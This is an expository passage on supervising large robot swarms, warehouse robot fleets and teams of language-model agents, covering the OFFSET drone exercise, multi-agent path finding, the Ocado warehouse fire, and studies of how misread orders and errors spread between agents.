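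### The exercise at Fort Campbell

OFFSET's final exercise took place at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The team had up to 139 drones and 44 ground robots, which cost between about $750 and $3,900 each. Printed tags around the town stood for things like bombs, enemies and useful information. Some tags could "neutralise" a vehicle, which then had to stop its task until it was revived.

The study covers 12 shifts by two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and microphones recorded speech and noise. An algorithm used these recordings to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds, on a scale where 60 or more counts as overload.

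Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range. These made up about 31 minutes out of 17 hours and were spread over eight of the 12 shifts.

Overload seems to have depended more on what was going wrong than on the number of vehicles. The longest period of overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, on a windy day when the radio network kept failing. The team had just restarted the system with 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander was struggling to get it to accept orders. Later in the same shift, with more than 100 simulated vehicles at work, the workload estimates mostly stayed in the normal range.

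The day before, important visitors watched the first 35 minutes of a shift, and the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. The commander was overloaded in 16% of the estimates while the visitors watched and in 5% afterwards. The longest period of overload that day lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds. It came after most of the visitors had left, while the commander was trying to find out which vehicles were still active and which needed new batteries.

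Software that picks out the robot a user would want to control, like that of Swamy and colleagues, might help a little, but choosing one robot is easier than keeping track of a whole swarm.

### How far to trust the workload figures

The commander's visual workload was probably among the heaviest demands in the system, but the study didn't measure it. The eye tracker didn't fit under the headset, so the researchers used an average value from a model of someone supervising a single drone. Their estimate of visual workload therefore wouldn't have risen when the commander had far too much to look at.

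Other errors may have made the estimates too high. Stress raises heart rate, which the algorithm can wrongly count as physical effort. The noise meter also kept failing, so the researchers replaced most of its readings with random values around the average. The commanders rated their own workload at 33 out of 100 on average, well below the algorithm's 47. The 3.1% is therefore quite uncertain, and it doesn't measure whether the commanders made good decisions.

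On the visitors' day, the team staged 91 real vehicles and deployed 74 of them. The commander deployed 103 different vehicles in total, including simulated ones. Two days later, the team staged 140 real vehicles, but two commanders shared them. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET system, which its developers took to the same exercise to test whether one person could command more than 150 vehicles.

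Many other people kept the swarm running. They watched for safety problems, changed batteries that lasted 10 to 20 minutes, ran the dispatcher and walked among the landed drones to revive them. Whenever the network had to restart, the dispatcher and every vehicle had to restart too. Drones of one model began to fall in gusts of 28 miles an hour, and the commander had to restore the position data feed before calling the others back. A commander said "We were flying blind" about another occasion, when the position data was at least half a minute out of date.

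Adams argues that delivery companies will need one person to be responsible for very large numbers of drones. The exercise makes this look more feasible, but a company estimating the labour saved would have to count the field crew as well.

The study also can't show whether a fixed list works better than inference, because it reports no mission score that would allow a comparison and nobody ran the same missions with vehicles that interpreted the commander's purpose themselves. It does show that trained people can direct a large group through prepared tactics and, at least by this measure, avoid being overloaded most of the time.

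### When a late order works better

Neglect time is how long an operator can leave an independent robot alone before its performance drops too far. A swarm may instead do better for a while when left alone, because its members need time to coordinate after each order. Researchers call this *neglect benevolence*. A new order that arrives too soon can disrupt a swarm that was about to settle.

In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people steered 40 simulated robots around a field with 40 hidden targets. When a user chose a direction, each robot's estimate of it was off by a random amount. Every two seconds, each robot checked its neighbours and turned toward the group's average direction. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at the same time, so the swarm had to stay together.

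This averaging works because the robots' errors are independent and partly cancel. It doesn't help if the user picks the wrong direction, since the whole swarm will then agree on that direction. Each new order also brings new errors, and the averaging has to start again.

Everyone steered the swarm under three conditions. One had no delay. In another, orders took 10 seconds to arrive and the map was 10 seconds out of date. The third had the same delays, but the display predicted where the robots would be when an order took effect.

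| Condition | Orders given | Connectedness of swarm | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with predicted positions | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

With a delay, people gave fewer orders and the swarm stayed better connected, which Walker and colleagues take as evidence of neglect benevolence. But people also found fewer targets, presumably because they were steering by outdated positions. When they had a delay but saw predicted positions, they gave about a third fewer orders than without a delay and found almost as many targets. The experiment suggests that frequent orders disturb a swarm, but not that waiting improves the final result.

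In other tasks, waiting can help. Suppose a robot slows down as it approaches its goal, covering about a tenth of the remaining distance each second. It has just set off for a point 10 metres away when the operator decides she wants it at 6 metres. If she corrects it immediately, it slows down for the nearer goal and takes about 41 seconds to get within 10 centimetres of it. If she lets it keep heading for 10 metres and corrects it only when it has almost reached 6, it takes about 9 seconds in total.

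In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for calculating the best time to give an order. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found that people can learn to estimate this time, especially with a display that shows how close the robots are to agreement.

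This helps a busy operator, because a delay that looks like wasted time may let the swarm settle. It doesn't apply to 20 robots that have each stopped to ask a question, since they won't make progress until she answers.

### When drones get in each other's way

The OFFSET commanders normally waited after a launch too, to let the drones resolve traffic jams by themselves. A drone that can't find a clear path hovers and keeps looking for one, which uses up its battery. If it stays blocked for long, the commander can nudge it to a different height or give it a new task. On the visitors' day, the commander began intervening earlier than usual to get the swarm moving.

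Brown and Adams analysed the first hour of that shift. They counted 241 blockages that lasted a minute or less, 195 of them under 30 seconds, and very few that lasted longer. The commander could probably have ignored most of the blockages.

Minutes with more new orders tended to have more new blockages (correlation 0.45). This could be partly because the commander was giving orders to free blocked drones. But the correlation was nearly the same in simulations where the mission plan ran without intervention, which suggests that sending out many vehicles at once was a large part of the cause.

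These jams are a form of error propagation that can occur even when every drone understands its order. An order to inspect 12 buildings sends out 60 drones, and each can choose a sensible route that blocks another drone. A fixed list of tactics doesn't prevent this, and it makes starting 60 drones at once very easy.

The planned launch area at Fort Campbell had room for only 206 of the 240 vehicles the team hoped to use, because the drones had to be kept a minimum safe distance apart and their satellite positioning could be wrong by up to 5 metres. Brown and Adams ran 1,600 simulations at two sites to find better ways to launch. Wider spacing reduced the total time drones spent blocked. Launching in two or three waves usually did too, but adding more waves reduced blocking little further or increased it. The best number of waves depended on which buildings the drones had to visit.

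The number of blockages was a misleading measure. When drones stood only 2 metres apart, blockages were often fewer but lasted much longer, because many drones couldn't get out of the launch area. An operator who judged layouts by the number of alerts might therefore choose one of the worst.

### Robots that only partly fail

A robot that partly fails can do more harm than one that fails completely. Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested this with ten small robots that moved together toward an infrared beacon. No robot could sense the beacon's direction alone. Robots in the beacon's light kept slightly farther from their neighbours than robots in the shade did, which made the group drift toward the beacon as long as it had at least five robots.

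The researchers then made some robots fail and timed how long the others took to leave them behind. A robot that lost all power was just an obstacle. One with failed motors but a working infrared signal held the group back, because the others kept treating it as part of the group.

| Failure | Average time to break free |
|---|---|
| None (time to travel the same distance) | 328 seconds |
| One robot, complete | 387 seconds |
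| Two robots, complete | 453 seconds |
| One robot, motors only | 879 seconds |
| Two robots, motors only | 1,279 seconds in 6 of 10 runs |

In the other four runs with two motor failures, the swarm never reached the beacon. Even in the successful runs, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the broken ones.

Adding robots makes this worse. A larger swarm is wider and moves more slowly, so the time it needs to break free grows in proportion to its size. More robots also mean more frequent failures. Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that each robot runs for eight hours on average before it fails, which gives these times:

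| Robots | Average time between failures | Time to break free of one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 20 | 24 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 40 | 12 minutes | 59 minutes |
| 100 | 5 minutes | 147 minutes |

In swarms of about 18 or more robots, the next failure usually comes before the swarm has escaped the last one. If a swarm can cope with failures in up to 10% of its robots, as the researchers assumed, their model gives a swarm of 40 a reliability of only 0.5.

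These figures are pessimistic because they count every failure as the worst kind and are extrapolated from ten robots. The OFFSET vehicles are probably less vulnerable because each plans its own route to an assigned place. A stranded ground robot may block a road, but it doesn't pull the others back.

If a robot detected that its motors had failed, it could switch off its signal, which should make it about as harmless as a robot without power. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) points out that many faults develop gradually, and proposes dealing with them before they hinder the swarm. In almost all the cases it tested, this worked at least as well as reacting after a fault had appeared.

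## Warehouse robots: central planning and human exception handling

The robots in most large warehouses get even narrower orders than the OFFSET drones. Each order has every field filled in, and a central program tells the robot when to move, turn and wait. People don't usually type commands like "Clear aisle 7" to such a fleet. A person or a program first has to break the job into separate tasks, which requires deciding where the goods should go before any robot moves.

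### Tasks with every field filled in

Hönig, Kiesel and colleagues (2019), in *Persistent and Robust Execution of MAPF Schedules in Warehouses*, a paper written partly at Amazon Robotics, define a task by four entries:

(shelf, station, time, return place)

One robot picks up the shelf, carries it to the station, and waits there for roughly the stated time while a worker takes items off it. The robot then puts the shelf in the return place. If aisle 7 has 40 shelves, clearing it takes 40 such tasks, each with its own return place.

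The software still makes many decisions. A task doesn't specify a robot, so the planner assigns one. It also chooses each robot's route and which robot goes first at a crossing. The planner's first objective is to keep the stations busy so that workers don't stand idle, and its second is to use as few robots as possible. The operator presumably doesn't care which robot carries which shelf, so the system can have considerable freedom without inferring much about what she wants.

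The form also limits what she can ask for. It has no field for a deadline, so if she needs one shelf before a truck leaves at three o'clock, she can't tell the planner, which may leave that shelf until last. Engineers could add one, but only if they think of it beforehand.

### Finding paths for many robots

The "MAPF" in the paper's title stands for *multi-agent path finding*, the problem of getting many robots to their goals without collisions. The software treats the floor as a grid. At each step, a robot can move to a neighbouring cell or wait. Two robots may not occupy the same cell at once or swap places. The usual aim is to minimize the total number of steps.

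Take a grid of nine cells, with columns A to C and rows 1 to 3. Robot 1 has to cross the middle row from A2 to C2, and robot 2 has to go down the middle column from B1 to B3. Each needs two steps, but both would enter B2 at the same moment. The best plan makes one of them wait:

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | C2 |
| Robot 2 | B1 | B1 | B2 | B3 |

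The robots now need five steps in total instead of four. Robot 2 could also go around the edge, but that would take it four steps instead of three.

Finding the best plan becomes impractical as the number of robots grows. Varambally, Li and Koenig report in *Which MAPF Model Works Best for Automated Warehousing?* that some methods can find nearly optimal plans for thousands of robots, but that industry widely uses a simpler method. Software plans each robot's path without considering the others, and each robot must reserve a cell before entering it, usually first come, first served. This prevents collisions, but traffic jams become a problem as more robots share the floor.

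### When one robot stalls

The plan in the table works only if both robots stay on schedule. If robot 1 stalls for one step, both robots enter B2 at step 2.

A *k-robust* plan prevents this by leaving more than k steps between two robots' visits to the same cell, so each robot can be up to k steps late. In the example, robot 2 waits one more step and enters B2 at step 3. The total rises to six steps, but a delay of one step no longer causes a collision.

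*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding and Executing* (Atzmon, Stern and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of this slack on a simulated warehouse map. With 15 robots, allowing for two delays per robot raised the total number of steps by only 0.6%, though planning took seven times as long. Slack adds many more steps at a bottleneck. If 20 robots have to pass through one cell in turn, the last can enter it at step 20 in an ordinary plan, but not until step 58 in a plan that allows for two delays per robot.

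No reasonable gap in the timetable is long enough for a robot that stalls for ten minutes. Hönig and colleagues therefore replace the timetable with an *action dependency graph*, which records the order in which robots must act. In the example, robot 2 may start to enter B2 only after robot 1 has reported leaving it, so the two don't collide however long robot 1 stalls.

The planner can also use the graph to rule out some plans that can't work safely. Suppose four robots fill a two-by-two square and each has to move into the next one's cell. Each must wait for the robot ahead of it, so none can start. Their plan appears in the graph as a loop.

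The graph prevents the collision, but when one robot is delayed, the robots that must wait for it are delayed too. Suppose the 20 robots at the bottleneck must keep their order and have no slack, and the first one stalls for five minutes just before the crossing. All 20 lose five minutes. If each idle robot loses 1 unit a minute, as before, the group loses 100 units, half of what it gains by clearing aisle 7 correctly.

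The software could let the other 19 go first. But if the first robot has stalled inside the crossing, changing the order doesn't help, and the others need new paths. Zahrádka, Woller and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Replan?*, point out that finding new paths takes more computing and that the new plan may be no better than the old one. They trained a small neural network on data from 12,000 simulated experiments to predict how much a new plan would save. The network recovered up to 94.6% of the savings that replanning could achieve.

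Atzmon and colleagues compared several responses to delays. They put 20 robots on a grid of 64 cells and gave each robot a fixed chance of failing to move at every step. The table shows the average total number of steps until all the robots had arrived.

| Response to a delay | 0.1% chance | 1% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other robots wait | 111 | 128 | 521 |
| All others wait, but only if a collision would follow | 109 | 117 | 283 |
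| Robots wait only for those due to enter a cell before them | 108 | 111 | 128 |
| The software makes a new plan after every delay | 108 | 108 | 111 |

The choice of response hardly matters when delays are rare, but when they are common, stopping the whole group takes almost five times as many steps as replanning. At the highest delay rate, replanning used about 27 seconds of computing time per run, while the other three responses needed almost none. Making robots wait only for those ahead of them gives most of the benefit of replanning without the computing time.

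Hönig and colleagues tested their graph in an Amazon Robotics simulator with 50 robots, 600 shelves and eight stations, and recorded no collisions. Computing a new plan took 15 seconds on average, but the robots followed the old one in the meantime, so none stood idle. Stations were in use 24% of the time over the first 500 seconds, compared with 9% when every robot had to finish its current step before any could start the next. Even 24% would leave the workers with little to do, so the comparison is more informative than the 24% figure itself.

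More slack doesn't always help, because larger gaps reduce unplanned waits but also make plans longer. In a simulation of the same warehouse, Varambally and colleagues found that allowing for a one-step delay raised the number of completed jobs by about 11% with one planning method and slightly lowered it with another.

Nearly all these results come from simulations. Hönig and colleagues also ran 12 robots together, six of them physical, and had no collisions even after they slowed one robot down and added an unexpected virtual obstacle. But their guarantee assumes that a robot stays close to its path and eventually finishes each action, and a robot with a broken wheel may do neither.

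### Amazon's fleet

The largest fleet belongs to Amazon, and most of the figures about it come from the company. In mid-2025, Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth robot and had robots in more than 300 facilities. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) compares the million robots with the company's 1.56 million employees, which is about three employees for every two robots. But the employee count includes people who never work with a robot, so the ratio can't be used to estimate how many robots one person supervises.

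Amazon also announced DeepFleet, an AI model for coordinating the fleet, and said it would improve the robots' travel time by 10%. Amazon Robotics' technical paper, *DeepFleet* (2025), instead compares how well four models predict the next 60 seconds of robot movement, using seven days of data from seven warehouse floors left out of training.

The model with the best results overall used only data on each robot's surroundings, including the 30 nearest robots. Its predicted paths were off by 8.7 metres on average, even after an adjustment for differences in timing. It was much better at predicting congestion, which the paper measures as the share of travel time that robots lose because others are in the way. Its error on this measure was 3.4%, so if robots really lost 20% of their time to congestion, its prediction would be off by about 0.7 percentage points. A model about nine times as large,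 which treated the whole floor as an image, had a congestion error of 187%.

Predicting congestion could help a planner avoid it, so a 10% improvement is plausible, but these tests don't measure travel time saved. DeepFleet also doesn't reduce the need to say where goods should go, because each robot's destination is part of the model's input.

### When a person has to step in

In the system that Hönig and colleagues describe, a robot that finds an unexpected obstacle stops, cancels its remaining moves and reports the problem. The planner can send robots around the obstacle but can't remove it, so a person may still have to clear it away.

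A person might also help remotely. When a robot arm fails to pick up an item, for example, a worker could mark on a camera image where it should grip. Requests like this can be quick to answer because the goal is already clear, and the worker can choose a grip without remembering why anyone wanted the item.

The number of robots one person can look after depends largely on how often the robots fail. If each robot runs for eight hours between problems and each problem takes five minutes to fix, the basic fan-out formula gives 97 robots per person. If the robots fail every two hours, the number drops to 25.

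Those numbers are invented, and Amazon's announcements don't include a real ratio. Amazon does say that advanced robotics at its warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, requires 30% more employees in reliability, maintenance and engineering, which suggests that robots still need plenty of human support. But the 30% presumably includes routine maintenance as well as rescues, so it doesn't measure how often robots get stuck.

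The fan-out formula also counts each breakdown as stopping only one robot. If a stalled robot holds up nine others, every minute it waits for help loses ten robot-minutes. A warehouse may therefore need more people on hand than the formula implies, even if they often have nothing to do. When several robots need help at once, it makes sense to start with the one blocking the most traffic.

### The fire at Erith

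A collision between robots can stop a whole warehouse. On 16 July 2021, a fire broke out at the online grocer Ocado's automated warehouse in Erith, south-east London. London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) reports that about 800 staff left the building before firefighters arrived. The brigade was called at 12:42, sent 15 fire engines and around 100 firefighters, and had the fire under control by 02:17 the next morning. No injuries were reported.

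The brigade was still investigating the cause when it published this account. *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders* (Bateman, 2021) reports that Ocado soon attributed the fire to a collision between three robots. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) says the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid the robots drive on.

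The disruption was much larger than the damage. The site handled up to 150,000 orders a week, and Ocado had to cancel thousands, according to CIR Magazine's *Ocado warehouse fire disrupts grocery service*. Deliveries from the site resumed on 18 July, and the following week Ocado sent out the first orders prepared there since the fire.

In 2019, a fire that followed an electrical fault destroyed Ocado's entire warehouse in Andover. The company said that many of the measures that contained the later Erith fire came from a 2019 safety review. Sprinklers and barriers can therefore limit the spread of fire, which no path planner deals with.

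The fire is a clear example of physical propagation, but it isn't evidence for or against obedient robots. Ocado didn't explain in its statement why the three robots collided. A mechanical fault, a lost signal or a software error could have caused it, and neither Ocado nor the fire brigade suggested that a robot had misread an order. Robots can collide whether they follow orders literally or correctly infer what the operator wants.

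### Wrong data

A robot with a fully specified task can still take the goods to the wrong place. The operator may choose "dock" from a menu when she means "storage", or a program may copy the wrong destination into every task for aisle 7. If 20 robots carry out those tasks, they lose 600 units, just as they would if they all misread a sentence. The robots have no reason to hesitate, because the tasks are clear.

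Mistakes in task data are easier to trace because the wrong destination is in the record. Software can also reject some of them automatically, such as a task for a shelf that doesn't exist or a return place that is already full, but it can't detect a wrong destination that is otherwise valid.

Some mistakes stay hidden for a long time. Suppose a worker puts a box of batteries on one shelf but records it as being on another. No one notices until a customer orders batteries, perhaps weeks later, and a robot brings the recorded shelf to a station. The robot has done its task correctly, and the worker at the station is the first to find out that the batteries aren't there. If robots delivered straight to a truck, the customer might be the first to find out.

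Structured tasks make errors of intent rare mainly because someone has to choose the destination beforehand. For ordinary sales, this takes little of an operator's attention, because a customer's order already specifies the item and software can turn the order into a task. Clearing an aisle for a repair crew involves no customer order, so somebody has to create the tasks, and typing a sentence would be much quicker than filling in 40 forms.

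### Orders in plain language

Amazon plans to let employees do roughly that with a new version of Proteus, a mobile robot that moves carts weighing up to nearly 400 kilograms. Employees will be able to give the new version, introduced in June 2026, tasks in conversational language instead of technical commands. The existing version works only in dock areas, at 25 U.S. sites, while the new one is meant to work wherever goods need moving in a warehouse.

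The new Proteus was still in laboratory trials when Amazon announced it. It is due in Europe in the first half of 2027, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). Such plans can change, as they did with Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms. Amazon announced Blue Jay in October 2025 but had stopped using it in its operations by February 2026, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025).

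Scott Dresser, vice president of Amazon Robotics, says an employee will tell Proteus what needs doing and the robot will work out "the priority, the route, the timing". Warehouse software already chooses routes and timing, but choosing priorities can require more inference about what people want. If two employees ask for a cart at the same time, the robot has to decide whose need matters more, even though both requests are clear. If someone asks it to get some carts out of the way, it has to find out or guess where to put them.

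Amazon's announcement doesn't explain when Proteus will ask for clarification or how many of the robots one employee will direct. As with the drone menus, software could turn each request into a completed form for the employee to check before the robot sets off.

Amazon is also trying out Project Eluna, which Greenawalt describes as an AI model that helps warehouse operators make better-informed decisions. If Eluna wrongly infers what an operator wants, it will give bad advice, which the operator can still reject before any robot moves.

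## Teams of language-model agents: how a mistake spreads

A warehouse planner sends each robot a task with four fields, and the robot receives all four. Language-model agents, by contrast, usually hand work to each other in ordinary sentences that one agent writes and another interprets. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a system for building personal AI agents, calls the interface between an orchestrator and a subagent "fundamentally a prompt". Even if the operator gives a complete order, part of it can therefore be lost before it reaches the workers.

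### From the operator to the workers and back

Suppose the operator tells an orchestrator, "Clear aisle 7 for the repair crew, and keep out of the dock while the truck is reversing." The orchestrator splits up the job and writes a prompt for each of 20 workers. The workers carry out their tasks and report back, and the orchestrator tells the operator the aisle is clear.

The orchestrator knows the dock rule, but it may leave the rule out of its prompts if it doesn't realise that the workers don't know it. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) tested how well models write prompts for the members of a team, and found that they often left out background that a role needed. Miss rates for one such piece of background ranged from 12.1% to 38.7% for roles that do the work, and from 17.3% to 44.9% for roles that review it. Models also sent instructions to the wrong role. Some put the instruction to read a file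 inside that file, where an agent would find it only after opening the file.

The rule can also arrive in a weaker form. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied cases where one agent had correctly found that something had to happen before the team could safely act. They kept the permissions fixed and varied only how this finding reached the agent that would act. When the finding reached that agent directly, it always remained a requirement. When it arrived as part of a summary or plan, it often became a caveat that the agent could acknowledge and then ignore. For example, "Do not enter the dock until the truck has left" might become "note that there is a truck at the dock", and a worker could read that note and still drive in.

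Permissions can get lost in the same way. *MasDrift* (2026) points out that an agent can receive the task without the limits the user put on it, even when nobody is attacking the system.

An orchestrator may also add its own inferences to an instruction. It might infer from the words "for the repair crew" that the goods will come back, and so write "take the goods to storage". The orchestrator may be only 80% sure, but the worker sees a definite instruction and has no reason to ask. Unless the prompt marks the destination as a guess, the worker can't tell that it didn't come from the operator.

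In SemaClaw, an orchestrator receives a subagent's result but not its reasoning. This is by design, so that the orchestrator doesn't have to read everything its subagents thought about. But if a subagent assumed that the cleaning cart counted as goods, the orchestrator may never learn of that assumption, and the operator hears only that aisle 7 is clear.

### How much gets lost

Suppose an order goes from the operator to an orchestrator, then to a team leader, then to a worker. If a condition survives each handover with probability 0.9, it reaches the worker with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73. An order with five such conditions arrives intact only about 21% of the time.

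These figures may be too pessimistic because they assume that losses are independent, so that a condition that has survived one handover is no more likely than any other to survive the next. If 10% of conditions are worded so confusingly that any agent would drop them, and the rest always get through, then 90% survive however many handovers there are.

The risk of an accident also depends on whether the orchestrator writes the dock rule once or 20 times. If it writes one prompt and copies it to all 20 workers, there is a 90% chance that they all get the rule and a 10% chance that none do. If it writes 20 separate prompts, each with an independent 90% chance of including the rule, there is only a 12% chance that they all get it. On average, two workers lack the rule in both cases, but one robot behind a reversing truck is enough for an accident, so copying is safer here.

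*AppSci-Bench* (2026) measured this kind of loss. Its orchestrator delegated coding and other work to subagents, which received only what it wrote to them and started a new conversation with each call. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator had a detail that the work required but never passed it to a subagent. Most of these cases were in compliance review, where builds with such a loss scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the others. The real rate may be higher, because a detail that the orchestrator passed on too late counted as the subagent's mistake. The 9.9% counts builds rather than single conditions, so its closeness to the invented 10% above is a coincidence.

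The simplest remedy is to send every worker the operator's own words along with its task. Symphony does something similar, since a fixed program gives each agent its ticket and the standing instructions. This makes the prompt longer, and models tend to follow longer prompts less reliably. But a worker that has the original order can notice that it doesn't mention "storage".

### How often the order is to blame

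The best-known classification of failures in such teams is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* from seven frameworks for building teams of agents, tested on more than 200 tasks. A later paper on automated investigations, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), lists the share of failures in each main MAST category as 44.2% for system design, 32.3% for misalignment between agents, and 23.5% for checking the work.

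Some researchers call the first category "specification" failures, which makes it sound as if nearly half of all failures start with a bad order. The breakdown shows something else:

| Failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Ignoring explicit task instructions | 11.8% |
| Acting outside the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Not recognising that the task is complete | 12.4% |
| Proceeding despite ambiguity instead of asking | 6.8% |
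| Drifting away from the assigned task | 7.4% |
| Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| Checking the work incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| Checking the work and wrongly approving it | 9.1% |

The first three rows fall under system design. In the first, the agent didn't follow an instruction it had been given, so a clearer order might not have helped. The rest of the category includes agents repeating steps they had already finished, which has little to do with what the operator wanted.

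In MAST, the category closest to mishandling an underspecified order is going ahead without asking, a form of misalignment between agents that makes up 6.8% of failures. The share is probably higher for a busy operator, because benchmark tasks are usually more explicit than "Clear aisle 7" and give agents fewer occasions to ask. If an agent never noticed the ambiguity, its failure might be counted in another category, such as drifting from the task. These percentages are shares of failures, so they don't show how often a run went wrong for each reason.

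### What "17.2 times" measures

A widely quoted figure on how errors grow in teams comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The latest version covers 260 configurations, combining nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with five ways of organising agents and six benchmarks (two of which leave out one model). The benchmarks include financial analysis, web research, software repair and planning in Minecraft. Every arrangement of agents had the same tools, prompts and computing budget.

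In the *independent* arrangement, several agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In the *centralised* one, an orchestrator directs the other agents and checks their work. In the *decentralised* one, agents debate each other. The *hybrid* has an orchestrator, but workers also talk to each other directly to some extent.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Failures relative to one agent | Trace-level error amplification |
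|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The claim that uncoordinated agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and that a central coordinator limits this to 4.4, comes from the last column. That column shows trace-level amplification, which estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text that agents produce along the way. It does not mean that a team fails 17 times as often as one agent, which would be impossible because one agent already fails on more than half the tasks. The third column compares final failures by dividing a team's average failure rate by a single agent's. Kim and colleagues put that factor at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. An independent team therefore fails somewhat more often than one agent, and a centralised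 team about equally often.

Oddly, the agents with the highest amplification never exchange messages and, by the study's count, have no coordination failures. Their errors can't have passed from one agent to another. Kim and colleagues explain that these agents duplicate each other's mistakes, which nobody corrects before they reach the final answer. That is closer to a shared misreading than to error propagation. The amplification figure also didn't help predict performance once the researchers had accounted for other measures of coordination.

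Across all benchmarks, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent on average, but results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, a centralised team completed 63.1% of tasks, compared with 34.9% for a single agent, a relative gain of 80.8%. On Minecraft planning, independent agents completed 17.0%, compared with 56.8% for a single agent, a relative loss of 70.0%.

In one example of what went wrong in Minecraft, a centralised team divided the job of making a wall among three agents. One researched the recipe, a second checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third made the wall. A single agent working alone looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made the wall. Financial analysis is easier to divide usefully, because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news.

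Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict how well each configuration would do. It explained only about 37% of the variation in configurations not used to fit it. It was better at comparing configurations, and picked the best one 87% of the time. Each trial had a small budget of about 4,800 tokens (pieces of text), so messages between agents used up tokens needed for the task. Teams with larger budgets may lose less.

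These results concern errors in general. A financial question in the benchmark has a right answer, and the agents know what the question is. The study doesn't measure how often a team answers a different question from the one the operator meant, so the 4.4 figure can't show that a central coordinator protects her from a misread order.

### How a false statement spreads

Two studies from 2026 follow a single mistake from agent to agent. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, treat it much as an epidemiologist treats an infection. They track one false statement, such as a claim that a program needs a particular version of a software library. An agent has adopted it if its output states the claim or depends on it. The chance that agent i has adopted it changes from one round to the next like this:

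sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) · [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

Here β is the chance that one agent's message convinces another, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the mistake between rounds. The product runs over all agents whose output agent i reads. If β is 0.37 and one of those agents has adopted the mistake, agent i adopts it with probability 37%. If three have, the probability is 1 − 0.63³, or 75%.

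A mistake that starts with one agent tends to grow at first if

βρ > δ

where ρ measures how densely the agents are connected (it is the largest eigenvalue of the table of who reads whom). For an orchestrator that exchanges messages with 20 workers, ρ is √20, or about 4.5. For 20 agents that all read each other, it is 19. Since δ can't be more than 1, the orchestrator's team can't stop the early growth by forgetting alone if β is above about 0.22.

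Xie and colleagues planted false statements in teams with different layouts and fitted the two numbers to what happened:

| Layout | β | δ | Agents that had adopted the mistake at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Layered | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Layered, with messages within a layer | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Decentralised | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

Once agents had adopted the mistake, they almost never dropped it (column δ). In the decentralised layout, each message was less convincing, but agents received more messages, and nearly all still adopted the mistake.

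The researchers fitted these curves to the results rather than predicting them. Adopting a false statement also doesn't always ruin the final answer. A mistake can spread even when the growth condition isn't met. In a chain where messages go only one way, such as one that carries an order from operator to worker, ρ is 0 and the condition never holds, but a mistake at the top can still reach everyone below.

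A misread order may be even harder to correct than a false fact. A robot told that a rack is empty can check the rack, but if it is told that the operator wants the goods in storage, it may find nothing in the warehouse to contradict that.

### Predicting the damage from each agent's response

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether measurements of individual agents can predict how a whole team responds to an error. Its method, REPA, runs the same question twice, once normally and once with an injected error, and another model scores how much each agent's input and output changed. REPA uses these scores to estimate how strongly each agent responds to a change in its input, then combines the estimates along the path the messages take.

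In its simplest form, the method is multiplication. If an error changes the orchestrator's plan by 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a worker's output changes half as much as its input, the worker's output should change by 0.4. The full method applies this calculation to four kinds of error at once, including false facts and departures from the sources, and allows for one kind turning into another.

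Yu and colleagues used three models from the Qwen family and six team layouts, mostly on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They then compared REPA's predictions with the measured effects on held-out questions. The average rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 would mean that the predicted order of the conditions was exactly right. A method that predicted the final effect from the injected error, without using the agents in between, reached 0.47.

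REPA predicted the size of the effect only slightly better than the direct method, with an average error of 0.22–0.24 compared with 0.25–0.26. It can show which team is more fragile, but it cannot reliably predict how much damage to expect.

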